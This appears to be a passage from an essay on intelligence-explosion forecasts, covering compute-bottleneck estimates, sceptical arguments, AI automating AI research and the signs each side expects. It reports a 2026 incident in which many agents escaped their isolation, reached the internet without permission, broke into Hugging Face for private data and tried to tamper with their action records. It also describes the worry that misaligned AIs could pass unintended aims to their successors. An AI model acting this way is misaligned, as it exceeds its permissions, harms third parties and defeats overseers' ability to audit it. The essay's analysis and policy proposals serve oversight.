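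One of Davidson's replies is weaker for AIs of ordinary ability. The economic estimates measure what happens when a firm adds more workers, and Davidson objects that AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best. But adding copies without making them smarter or faster is very close to the case the economists studied. The bottleneck should therefore limit moderate AIs more than brilliant ones, making it harder for them to end the period in which AIs are less intelligent than the best humans.

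In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the compute bottleneck in AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy far more computing power per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages, that suggests computing can replace people. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more of either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input sets a limit.

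Whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how research computing is measured. If it is measured as raw computing power, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is 2.58, and a shortage would not stop an explosion. But the largest models grew enormously over the decade, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. If computing is instead measured as the number of experiments a company can run near the size of the largest models, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

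Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, which they warn could badly distort the second estimate in particular. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. The crucial question is whether experiments on small models still predict what works in large ones, and Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed.

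### Doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives five broader reasons to doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. He argues that the claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Good ideas become harder to find, as they did in computer hardware, where research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

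Thorstad also warns against assuming that a curve will continue just because it has fitted the data so far. A 1960 model fitted the past growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026.

The last of the five reasons is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord notes that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The same progress can look slow on one scale and fast on another, and nobody knows which scale is right for intelligence.

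Thorstad argues against the claim that AIs will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". AIs that are already close to the best humans may need only a small advance to surpass them. Thorstad could therefore be right to doubt an intelligence explosion, and AIs could still stay less intelligent than the best humans for only a short time.

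Ord's own doubt is about the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. If this time has a minimum, progress can accelerate very sharply but cannot become infinitely fast, however much each generation improves on the last. Training a new model can now take three months or more, which would allow at most four generations a year, even with a billion copies at work. Some improvements, such as rewriting the software around a model, are much quicker, but Ord expects these to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

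He thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would speed up as machines replaced people in the process, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. Limits in the training data or in the AIs that started the explosion might make it level off well short of perfect intelligence. The mathematics doesn't imply that this plateau would be above the best humans in every field.

### If moderate AIs build their successors

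AIs already do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2021 the company's staff wrote all their code themselves. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AIs completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

Even if the period is brief, moderately intelligent AIs could do lasting harm if they are trusted to train their successors. Chan and colleagues worry that misaligned AIs could "poison" the next generation by passing on aims that people never intended, while the people who might have noticed lose their role in the work and eventually the skill to check it.

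They cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests and meant them to work in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This was far from a catastrophe, but it is more direct evidence than Vaid's experiments that many copies can coordinate against their instructions, and the agents were not superintelligent.

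Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how much AI research is automated, prepare ways of pausing it, and consider having outsiders test new models before companies use them internally. These measures would be useful however long the period lasts, because they would also apply to a large workforce of AIs that never became much cleverer.

### What each side expects to see

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about what might limit automation. Eleven mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles.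 Company researchers see the newest models first, but they also have reasons to believe in their employers' plans, and academics told the interviewers that they risked ridicule if they took the idea seriously. (The authors had invited 182 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.)

The interviews also show how hard it is to choose a decisive test in advance. One professor suggested watching for an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without errors. Claude's agents have since written 13 million lines of checked proof, but the best models still can't do the jobs of Epoch AI's staff.

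Sceptics have been partly wrong too. In *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 post on his blog Interconnects, Nathan Lambert saw no sign that language models would become far better than people in particular fields, as the program AlphaGo had at Go. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are a fairly clear counterexample. His argument about AI research has held up better. He described this research as messy and dependent on hunches and close attention to data, with no simple score to optimise.

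If the period is short, the productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues measure should pass 15% and stay above it. The time between generations of models should also shrink, and the remaining weaknesses in judgement should disappear about as fast as the weaknesses in coding did. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AIs will be able to complete AI research projects that last months.

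If AIs are going to stay less intelligent than the best humans for long, companies should find that doubling the number of AI researchers makes less and less difference, and that each burst of progress fades once the easy improvements are gone. Models would keep getting better at work that a computer can check, but managers would still send back much of their other work. Lambert also expects companies to devote a falling share of their chips to research and a rising share to customers, since a company with a runaway loop of AI self-improvement would have little reason to use chips for chatbots. That sign is ambiguous, though, because even a company with such a loop might serve customers to pay for its next generation of chips.

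Yudkowsky and Soares would expect any new ability to spread to huge numbers of copies almost at once, as has already happened with each major AI release. This would happen whether or not the copies were about to become much more intelligent.

Outsiders may not be able to see most of these signs. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use. Ord suggests making companies report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing any company uses to run AI researchers, which is the closest measure there is of how many it has.
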